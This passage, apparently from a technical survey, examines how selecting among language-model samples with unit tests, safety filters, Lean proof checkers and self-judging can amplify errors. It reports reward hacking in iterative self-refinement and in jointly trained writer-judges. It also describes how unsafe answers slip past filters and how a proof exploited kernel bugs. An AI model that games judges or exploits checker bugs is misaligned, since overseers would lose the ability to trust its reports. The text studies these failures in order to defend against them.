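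The experiments by Stroebl and colleagues probably make unit tests look better than they are in practice. People wrote the tests in both benchmarks, whereas a developer with a new task often has none and must ask a model to write them. The models in the study also could not change the tests, but coding agents sometimes can.

### Safety filters

Companies often put a safety filter in front of a reward model. The filter rejects answers that look harmful, and best-of-n returns the highest-scoring remaining answer. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied how errors in the two stages combine in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. The filter lets some unsafe answers through, which they call contamination. The reward model may then score those answers above the safe ones, which they call amplification.

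If a program picks at random from the accepted answers, contamination is its only problem, and the ceiling formula gives the rate. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of answers are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. A random pick from the accepted answers is therefore unsafe 2.5% of the time. The unsafe answers have lower true reward on average, but the reward model's errors on them are five times as widely spread. With 8,192 samples, best-of-n returned an unsafe answer 99.96% of the time.

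This can happen with an arbitrarily good filter. If the reward model gives its highest scores to the unsafe answers that pass the filter, those answers are like the one-in-a-million disaster described earlier. A better filter only increases the number of samples needed to find one.

The effect was much milder with real models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from collections designed to elicit harmful answers and drew 256 responses to each from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3 and used a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to determine which were actually unsafe. The table gives the share of returned responses that were unsafe.

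| Reward model | n = 1 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 9.1% | 6.8% |

Both rows use the same responses and the same filter, so the difference comes from the ranking. At n = 256, every response that passed the filter was unsafe in 1.6% of cases under either reward model. In the remaining unsafe selections, an unsafe response outscored every safe one. This happened in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. A good reward model can therefore make a leaky filter safer as n grows, at least up to 256 samples. The HarmBench classifier also makes errors, so the absolute rates are less certain than the difference between the two rows.

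Wachi and colleagues also applied the chi-squared rule to the accepted answers. They proved that if a fraction κ of accepted answers is unsafe, the share of unsafe answers returned can exceed κ by at most

√((C − 1) κ (1 − κ)),

where C is the average likelihood ratio of the returned answers, now measured against the accepted ones. With κ = 2.5% and C = 2, the share could reach 18%. A quantilizer over the accepted answers that keeps the top half also has C = 2, but its cap on every answer holds the share to 5%. In the experiment, the chi-squared rule stayed closer than best-of-n to the rate for random choice. That was an advantage with Beaver and a disadvantage with Skywork, where it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time against 6.8% for plain best-of-n.

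### Proof checkers

Unit tests and filters accept some wrong answers, but a proof checker is supposed to accept none. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, theorems and proofs are written as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. For the theorem as written in Lean, f is zero, so the ceiling is 100% even if only one attempt in a billion succeeds. A developer can therefore search as much as the budget allows without losing correctness.

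In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean, but none of the withdrawn ones did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a mathematicians' blog about Lean. This is what we would expect if Lean works, though three papers with a single shared error are not much evidence.

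Lean checks only the statement in the code, which may not be the theorem in the paper. Among 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, the code for about 38 does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not presented the code as covering every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers its main theorem.

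Mistranslations can be subtle. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks correct but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a typing error required n to be at least 3 and also at most 2, no n would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

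Heavy search makes the danger worse when the same system writes both the statement and the proof. If one attempt in 10,000 contains a real proof and one in 50 contains a mistranslated statement that is easy to prove, only about one accepted attempt in 200 proves the intended theorem. If a mathematician sets the statement before the search begins, the system can't substitute an easy mistranslation, and f returns to zero.

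Checking a formal statement can be a lot of work. Stating the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof the company Axiom has formalized in Lean, takes about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. A random slip in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. This evidence is weaker if a system tries many versions of the definitions until one works.

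A Lean proof also need not follow the written argument it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That result concerns the worst case, and mathematicians routinely agree on what a particular theorem means. If the Lean statement is correct, a proof that Lean accepts establishes the theorem even if the written version has faults. But it does not show that the written version is right, which matters to a reader who wants to learn from the argument or reuse part of it.

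### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is itself a program, and search can find its bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof was invalid because it exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Lean's developers fixed their own bug within an hour of receiving a report that isolated it.

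Two checkers with unrelated bugs should rarely accept the same bad proof by accident. This proof passed both because its construction fitted both bugs, so the errors were not independent, contrary to the assumption in the two-test calculation. The ceiling formula also shows why a disproof of a famous conjecture deserves extra suspicion. If the conjecture is true, no valid disproof exists, so p is zero and every disproof that a checker accepts is wrong, however small f is.

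Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a proof with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a mathematical proof that it accepts nothing inconsistent, assuming the consistency of a standard kind of set theory. Claude models wrote both the kernel and that proof under close human supervision. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so the developers also translated con-leche into Rust, where the same bug is unlikely to exist.

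Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. He adds that mathematicians turned to the new kernel in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Even a flawless kernel checks only whether a proof is valid. Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author first isolated the code from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files while Lean was processing it. Only the likelihood-ratio cap limits hidden harms of this kind. If Lean accepts one attempt in a million, harmful code that appears in one attempt in 10 million could appear in as many as 10% of accepted proofs.

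## When a model judges its own samples

Proof checkers and unit tests cover only a small part of what people ask language models to do. For everything else, the easiest judge to use is often the model that wrote the answers, because it needs no extra training and usually has relevant knowledge. But if the model has learned something false, that error may lead it both to write a wrong answer and to approve it.

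### Voting

The simplest form of self-judging is a majority vote, also called self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) drew 40 worked solutions to each problem and returned the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

A vote among samples can pick the right answer even if the model is usually wrong. Suppose 30% of samples are right and the rest are scattered over 70 wrong answers, each with a probability of 1%. With 40 samples, the right answer gets about 12 votes, and no wrong answer is likely to get more than three. But if 40% of samples instead share the same wrong answer, accuracy falls from 30% with one sample to about 22% with 40 and below 1% with 400.

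Accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples only on questions where the most common answer is right, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes the rise without this condition. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorted questions by difficulty and found that voting helped on easy ones but made no difference or did harm on hard ones. A benchmark average does not show this because the gains on easier questions outweigh the losses.

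Strong agreement among samples does not rule out a shared mistake either. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) cites tests in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. In 60% of the errors, the model gave largely consistent answers when the question was reworded, and in most of these cases it gave the same wrong answer to every version.

Reasoning before answering makes this kind of repetition more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that the parameters stayed the same, and drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

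C = Σ m(m − 1) / (k(k − 1)),

where k is the number of wrong answers and the sum runs over the distinct wrong answers, each of which appears m times. If three of five wrong answers are the same and the other two differ from everything else, C is 6/20, or 30%. The results for the 32-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| Problems | C without reasoning | C with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 30% | 49% |
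| AIME (competition mathematics) | 10% | 19% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 59% | 77% |

The smaller model showed the same pattern on all five sets, and the effect remained when Althoubi compared only problems that both modes often got wrong. But reasoning also made wrong answers much rarer. The share of problems on which most samples were wrong fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over the two models and five sets. On MATH-500, these two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether or not the models reasoned first.

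### Scores, comparisons and confidence

Many tasks have no short final answer to count, and two good essays or programs are almost never identical. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes universal self-consistency, in which a model judges which response agrees best with the others. A developer can also have the model score each of its answers separately, then return the highest-scoring one, as in ordinary best-of-n.

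When a model scores each of its samples separately, the scores tend to bunch at the top of the scale. *V1* (Singh, Li et al., 2026) describes a programming problem for which a Qwen3 model gave 12 of its 16 solutions 10 out of 10. When most candidates tie for the top score, best-of-n is close to a random choice. On another problem, the only correct solution got 8 and a wrong one got 10.

Singh and colleagues therefore had the model read two solutions side by side and rate both. The program first compares every solution a minimum number of times, then pairs solutions with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament, because those comparisons help most in determining the ranking. A comparison counts for more when the two ratings are further apart. On the hardest problems in a set of 131 programming tasks, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters solved 40.2% with one sample and 63.9%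 when it chose among 16 in this way.

They also tested the method on the 300 software bugs in SWE-bench Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each bug and then chose one without being able to run the code. Taking the first patch fixed 26.3% of the bugs, scoring patches one at a time fixed 28.3%, and comparing them in pairs fixed 33.3%. The model evidently had some ability to recognize its better patches, but it used little of that ability when scoring them one at a time.

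A third approach avoids asking the model anything and uses the probabilities it computed while writing. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) defines the self-certainty of an answer with T tokens as

−(1/(TV)) × Σ ln(V × p),

where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, p is the probability of a possible next token, and the sum covers every vocabulary token at every position in the answer. This is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's prediction. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50–50 prediction scores 0, a 60–40 prediction scores 0.02 and a 90–10 prediction scores 0.51.

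A model can be confident even when its reasoning is poor. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that a model that sees several promising approaches divides its probability among them, which lowers its confidence early on. Selecting for confidence may therefore favor samples that committed to one approach too soon. In Althoubi's experiments, a higher probability on the final answer predicted that the answer was right when Qwen3-8B answered directly, but that it was wrong when the model reasoned first. Althoubi also tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, with eight models on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote.

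### How shared errors lower the ceiling

Two judges have correlated errors if they are wrong on the same items more often than their separate error rates would predict. The same idea applies to a generator and its judge, where selection depends on how often the judge accepts the particular wrong answers the generator tends to give.

In the earlier verifier example, 30% of samples were right, and the verifier accepted 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The ceiling on accuracy was 89%. If the judge shares a misconception with the generator on this question, it may accept 40% of wrong answers instead, and the ceiling is then

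0.27 / (0.27 + 0.28) ≈ 49%.

A judge can also make the answers worse. Suppose it solves the question again and accepts a sample only if the two answers match. This is equivalent to drawing pairs of samples until both answers in a pair agree. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, it will write and accept the right answer in 9% of attempts and that wrong answer in 36%. Accuracy therefore falls from 30% to about 20% among accepted answers.

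A benchmark average can make a model look like a good judge of its own samples. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 10% on the rest, where it has a misconception. As a judge, it accepts 90% of right answers in both groups, but it accepts 5% of wrong answers in the first group and 60% in the second.

| Questions | Unselected accuracy | Ceiling with this judge | Ceiling if the judge did not share the misconception |
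|---|---|---|---|
| No misconception | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Misconception | 10% | 14% | 67% |
| All | 74% | 82% | 93% |

The developer sees an overall improvement of eight percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from questions the model could already answer, because the judge detects slips but not the misconception.

### Do models favor their own answers?

Many studies have found self-preference, in which a model rates its own writing above equally good writing by others. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 2,000 news articles and then judge pairs of summaries. They showed each pair in both orders because order alone often changed the verdict. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%.

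These summaries had no human ratings, but the models' scores could still reveal bias. If GPT-4 gives its own summary a 60% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance, the two judgments can't both be right, because the chances add up to 120%. For each pair of models, these self-preference scores added up to more than 100%.

The study also tested whether models prefer their own texts because they recognize them. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reached over 90%. Models that became better at recognizing their own summaries also favored them more, and the same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts. In one of the two sets of articles, swapping the authorship labels made both GPT models favor the summary labeled as theirs. These results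 suggest that recognition causes the preference, though the researchers say the correlation does not prove it.

Results from newer studies differ on how common and how strong the bias is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges of medical answers favored their own answers, placing them 1.22 ranks higher on average than the other judges did. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), self-grading raised scores by 2.6 points on average, but by 12.9 points for the weakest of 11 models. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 were lenient toward their own assessments of business risk, while GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were harsh. On university-level proofs, *QEDBENCH* (2026) found almost no preference for models of the same family after accounting for proof quality.

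Self-preference may be less harmful in best-of-n than in comparisons between models. When every candidate comes from the same model, adding a fixed bonus to all their scores doesn't change which one is selected. The bias does harm if the candidates come from several models, if the judge accepts everything above a fixed score, or if the bonus is larger for some of the model's answers than others.

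That last case is another instance of the shared misconception. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to separate justified self-preference from the harmful kind. Much of the self-preference of capable models was justified because their answers were better. The harmful kind persisted mainly on questions that the judge answered badly, and on those questions it was stronger in more capable models. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

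### When checking is easier than answering

The case for self-judging is that recognizing a good answer can be easier than producing one. A person who can't solve a Sudoku puzzle can still check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the gain in accuracy when a model filters or reweights its answers by its own verdicts.

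Researchers drew 128 answers to each question from models in several families. For the largest Qwen-2 model (72 billion parameters), the gap depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Accuracy before filtering | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 41% | less than 1 point |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles | 9% | 17 points |

Checking a trivia answer requires knowing the same fact as giving it, so a model gains little by judging its own answer. The Sudoku result fits the theory better, but the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on the puzzles. An easy check is useful only if the model can carry it out. On school mathematics, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a verdict. When Song and colleagues varied the generator and judge separately, the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger generator, whose mistakes were harder to spot.

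A model judging its own samples can catch slips more easily than misconceptions. If random sampling produces 7 × 8 = 54, the model will probably detect the error when it rereads the line. But if most of its samples apply the wrong theorem, it will probably approve that theorem when it checks them.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. Its measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy. This pools all accepted answers, so questions with a high acceptance rate count for more. In the misconception table, pooling would predict 86% accuracy after selection, while repeated sampling would reach 82%. The measure still tracked the actual gains closely when the researchers let generators try up to ten times.

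Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by models of other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers that came from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Shared errors would explain this, but Lu and colleagues also suggest that self-checking gains little when a model has already corrected the errors it can find while solving the problem. Qwen3 models, for example, used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

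Training can make self-checking much more effective. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their proof-writing model tended to declare its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had mathematicians score proofs and trained a verifier to predict the scores. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing its flaws, so they trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. They then rewarded the proof writer both for writing good proofs and for assessing them honestly.

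The resulting model could judge its own work well. The proofs it picked from 32 attempts, using its own scores, were clearly better than average, though this test was graded by the trained verifier, not by people. With much more computation, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, as graded by mathematicians. The best human scored 90. When used, the model still judged its own proofs, but its standards came partly from experts, so its judgments contained information that the untrained proof writer lacked.

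### Measuring independence

Developers often try to avoid shared errors by using a judge from another company, or several judges. This helps less than it would if models from different companies made independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

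Plain agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the models would agree if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 52% of them. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is 0.5. The full measure uses the models' probabilities for each option, so a choice made with low probability counts for less than one made with high probability.

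Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged 71% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family to be right, and 67% of those from a larger Llama model. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across 130 models, errors became more similar as accuracy rose.

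For a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between judges is ρ, a panel is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent judges, however many the developer adds. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, so the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and a larger panel of similar models could not exceed 2.6. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the reference answers were the majority views of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time.

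*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark where one response in each pair is known to be better. The frontier group contains the three models in the second row and three Gemini models.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
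| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the second row made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Mistakes in the benchmark may explain some of this. If a reference answer is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right is marked wrong. Suppose three judges each err independently on 4% of pairs and 4% of the reference answers are wrong. Their measured accuracy would be about 92% and their measured error correlation about 0.46, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had little effect on their estimate for small open models, but those models make so many errors of their own that a few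 bad labels hardly matter.

The effective number is also a poor guide to which panel to use. According to the paper, mixing frontier and open models gave the highest majority-vote accuracy, but on RewardBench the three models in the second row did better on their own. The mixed panel was the most accurate on a second dataset, about safety, at 71.3%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem with voting. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

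A weak second judge can still add a lot if it makes different errors from the first and an answer must pass both. With the shared misconception, the first judge's ceiling was 49%, and adding a second judge that always gives the same verdicts leaves it there. If the second judge instead accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent of the first judge's, the ceiling rises to 77%. Song and colleagues found some of this benefit even within one model. Combining two ways of asking a 1.5-billion-parameter model for its verdict gave a gap of 7.7 points, compared with 5.3 and 2.8 for the two methods separately.

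A developer choosing a judge for best-of-n can use questions with known answers to measure how often each candidate judge accepts the generator's most common answer when it is wrong. With 30 such questions, a judge that accepts 5% of these wrong answers would accept one or two, and a judge that accepts 40% would accept about 12. Thirty wrong answers to the same question would be far less informative, because they may all contain the same misconception.

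### What the n-fold cap still covers

The n-fold cap holds for any judge, even if the model makes the same errors in judging as in generating and selection therefore brings no benefit. It also holds for pairwise tournaments and confidence scores, as long as the candidates are independent draws and the program returns one of them.

The cap offers little protection against a misconception, because it is already common in the base distribution. A developer has to improve the model or find a judge that doesn't share the misconception.

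Majority voting is even milder than the cap requires. A final answer with a probability of one in a million has about a one in 200 million chance of appearing twice among 100 samples, and if it appears only once, it loses to any answer that appears twice. Voting therefore makes rare final answers even rarer, including excellent ones. But because it compares only final answers, it would not detect harmful code that could be present in a program whose output matches the others.

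### When the judge's comments shape the next answer

The cap no longer applies if the model revises an answer in response to its own criticism. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, another copy rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Three people independently rated every version using the same criteria.

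When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, its scores were similar to the human ratings for the original essays but then rose well above them. The human ratings stalled and then fell in the last round. People and the judge agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but they disagreed about depth, detail and style. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, though its scores and the human ratings did not move in opposite directions.

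Pan and colleagues then gave the revised essays to a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the earlier drafts and comments. Its scores stayed close to the human ratings. The inflation also became statistically insignificant when the writer and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Sharing parameters was therefore not enough to cause the inflation in this experiment. It appeared when the two copies also shared a conversation history. The study was small and used old models, but the remedy of having the judge read each draft without its history is easy to apply.

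Merging several answers into a new one also breaks the cap, because the result is not a draw from the base distribution. Singh and colleagues tested a method in which a model repeatedly combines groups of its own solutions. This can improve the average solution, but the share of problems with at least one correct candidate fell with each round because the model discarded rare correct answers.

Self-rewarding training uses a model's judgments of its own samples to update its parameters. Song and colleagues had models filter their own solutions to GSM8K problems, trained the models on the solutions they accepted, and repeated the process. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to produce a correct answer in a few attempts but less likely to produce one in many attempts.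 Song and colleagues suggest that the models could not recognize rare correct answers and had settled on wrong ones.

Training one model to both write and judge samples can also reward useless behavior. Singh and colleagues trained a model to do both for programs, using real tests to show which programs worked. In one failure, the judge learned to give every program a middling score, which was never badly wrong but didn't distinguish working programs from broken ones. The researchers prevented this by rewarding only scores close to the correct value. In another, the writer produced empty programs because the judge earned reward for correctly rejecting them. The researchers prevented this by training the judge only on pairs that contained at least one working program.

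## Selection repeated at each step or each training round

Best-of-n selects once, from finished answers, so it can make an answer at most n times as likely. Many systems select repeatedly. Some choose among several versions of each step while the model is still writing. Others keep the best programs so far and ask for variations on them, or train a model on selected answers and then select from the new model's answers. Each round can make an answer more likely by some factor, and the factors from successive rounds multiply.

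Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 steps, and a program draws four versions of each step and keeps the highest-scoring one before moving on. It generates 80 steps, as much text as four complete answers. Each selection can make a step up to 4 times as likely, so a whole answer can become up to 4^20, or about 10^12, times as likely. The usual formula gives at most 0.64 nats of KL divergence per selection, or at most 12.7 nats over 20 selections. Best-of-n would need about 900,000 complete answers to reach that figure.

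The last column of the table is for a harmful answer that requires 20 specific choices. The base model makes each one half the time, so the answer's base probability is about one in a million. The scorer always scores the harmful choice highest.

| Rule | Text generated, in whole answers | Cap on any answer | Limit on KL divergence (nats) | Chance of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 4 in a million |
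| Best-of-80 | 80 | 80 | 3.39 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Best of 4 at each of 20 steps | 4 | about 10^12 | 12.7 | 27% |

At each step, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the four draws makes the harmful choice. The chance that this happens at all 20 steps is 0.9375^20, or about 27%. These settings are realistic, since the beam search in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) draws four candidates for each next step and runs for at most 20 steps.

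### When repeated decisions compound

The compounding is much weaker if a single step causes the harm. Suppose that, whatever came before, the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a dangerous line at the next step. Choosing the best of four raises that chance to at most four in a million at each step, so the risk over the whole answer rises at most about fourfold. The same is true of an assistant that answers 20 unrelated questions, because the hidden harms of its answers add up.

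Repeated selection causes problems when early choices change what later ones can do. A selected first step may lead to a situation where dangerous second steps are common, and the base model might hardly ever have reached that situation. MIRI lists this among the known weaknesses of Taylor's proposal, noting that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

One remedy is to quantilize the agent's whole policy, meaning its rule for acting in every situation. Let Z(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s, with later moments counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the same share under the base policy. Some states carry a hidden penalty, which is never negative and averages at most 1 under the base policy. A "quantilal" policy maximizes

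(average reward under Z) − η × (the largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s)),

where η sets the importance of the hidden penalty. The largest ratio appears because an adversary would put the whole penalty on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the base policy. The agent gets one cap for its entire course of action, so it cannot use up a new cap at every step.

Given a model of how actions lead from one state to another, an algorithm can find such a policy in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states. But for a language model, every partial text is a separate state, and there are far too many to list. The penalty must also be assigned to individual states, so if two purchases are dangerous only in combination, the state must record the first purchase.

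A simpler design lets an agent explore step by step but select only once. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent explores until it has seen every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and 10 of 1,000 states display a false reward. If 100 states show at least 0.9, at most 10 of those are false, so the true reward of the state the agent picks averages at least 0.81. An agent that instead went to the state with the highest observed reward could end up staying in a worthless one. The design works only where an agent can safely visit every state and then stay in the one it picks.

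### Guiding each token

Reward-guided decoding changes the probability of each token as the model writes. It needs a score for unfinished answers, and the natural choice is a value function, which gives the average proxy reward the base model would get if it finished the answer from that point. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues trained a network to estimate this value in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023). In one version, the base model writes complete answers, a reward model scores them, and the network learns to predict the final score from each partial answer. In another, the network learns to match its own average prediction one token later.

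At each step, the program multiplies the base probability of every possible next token by e^(λV), where V is the estimated value after adding that token and λ sets how strongly V affects the choice. If two tokens have the same base probability and V is higher by 1 for the first, then λ = 2 makes the first about 7.4 times as likely as the second.

This rule selects hundreds of times per answer, but the effect does not compound if the value function is exact. The rule multiplies the base model's probability for each token by e^(λ × change in V), divided by the average of that quantity over tokens sampled from the base model. The average change in V under the base model is zero, so the divisor is never below 1. Over a whole answer, the changes in V add up to the final reward minus the starting value. The rule therefore makes no answer more than e^(λR) times as likely, where R is the range of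 the reward, regardless of the answer's length.

Mudgal and colleagues also proposed a blockwise version, which draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest estimated value and repeats. Selection compounds in this version because it uses only the order of the scores. If the continuations are almost equally good, token guidance barely changes their probabilities, while blockwise selection still takes the top one. Ignoring the size of the scores protects plain best-of-n from rare, enormous errors, but here it lets trivial differences affect the choice as much as large ones at every step.

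Mudgal and colleagues extend a theorem by Beirami and colleagues to show that the KL divergence of blockwise selection is at most the best-of-K formula times the number of blocks. They restricted their comparisons to divergences below 10 nats because earlier work had found clear overfitting above that. The example with 20 steps could exceed this limit with only four candidates per step.

Because its selection compounds, blockwise selection reached the same reward as best-of-K with up to 10 times fewer candidates. It can also show the user each block as soon as it is chosen, whereas best-of-K has to finish all K answers before it can show one.

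### Small errors and backtracking

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of small errors in the value function. They aim to sample from the tilted distribution and define the value of a partial answer as the average of e^(βr) over the base model's completions. With exact values, a program can sample from this distribution one token at a time. They point out that a factor of at most 2 per step can compound to 2^H over H steps, so step-by-step guidance can take exponentially less computation than drawing complete answers and rejecting most of them.

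In practice, developers have to learn the value function from samples or use a rougher measure of progress, as Khanov and colleagues did in ARGS (2024), another method that reweights tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues show how a small error can grow. In their example, an answer is a string of the letters a, b and c, the base model picks each letter at random, and only strings without a c are acceptable. The value function is correct except that it overrates partial strings ending in a by, say, 10%. The program then picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

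This error hardly matters in a short string, but a string of 400 a's is about 100 million times as likely as it should be. A typical string of 10,000 letters has almost five standard deviations too many a's. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that the distance from the target distribution grows at least in proportion to the per-letter error times the square root of the length, until the two distributions barely overlap.

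Errors do not compound in this way if the value of each partial answer is the correct average of the values one step later, even if the value function describes the wrong reward. Training a network by ordinary regression does not guarantee that its values meet this condition.

Their remedy, called VGB, lets the program delete tokens as well as add them.

1. Give each possible next token a weight equal to its base probability times the estimated value of the longer text.
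2. Give deletion of the last token a weight equal to the estimated value of the current text.
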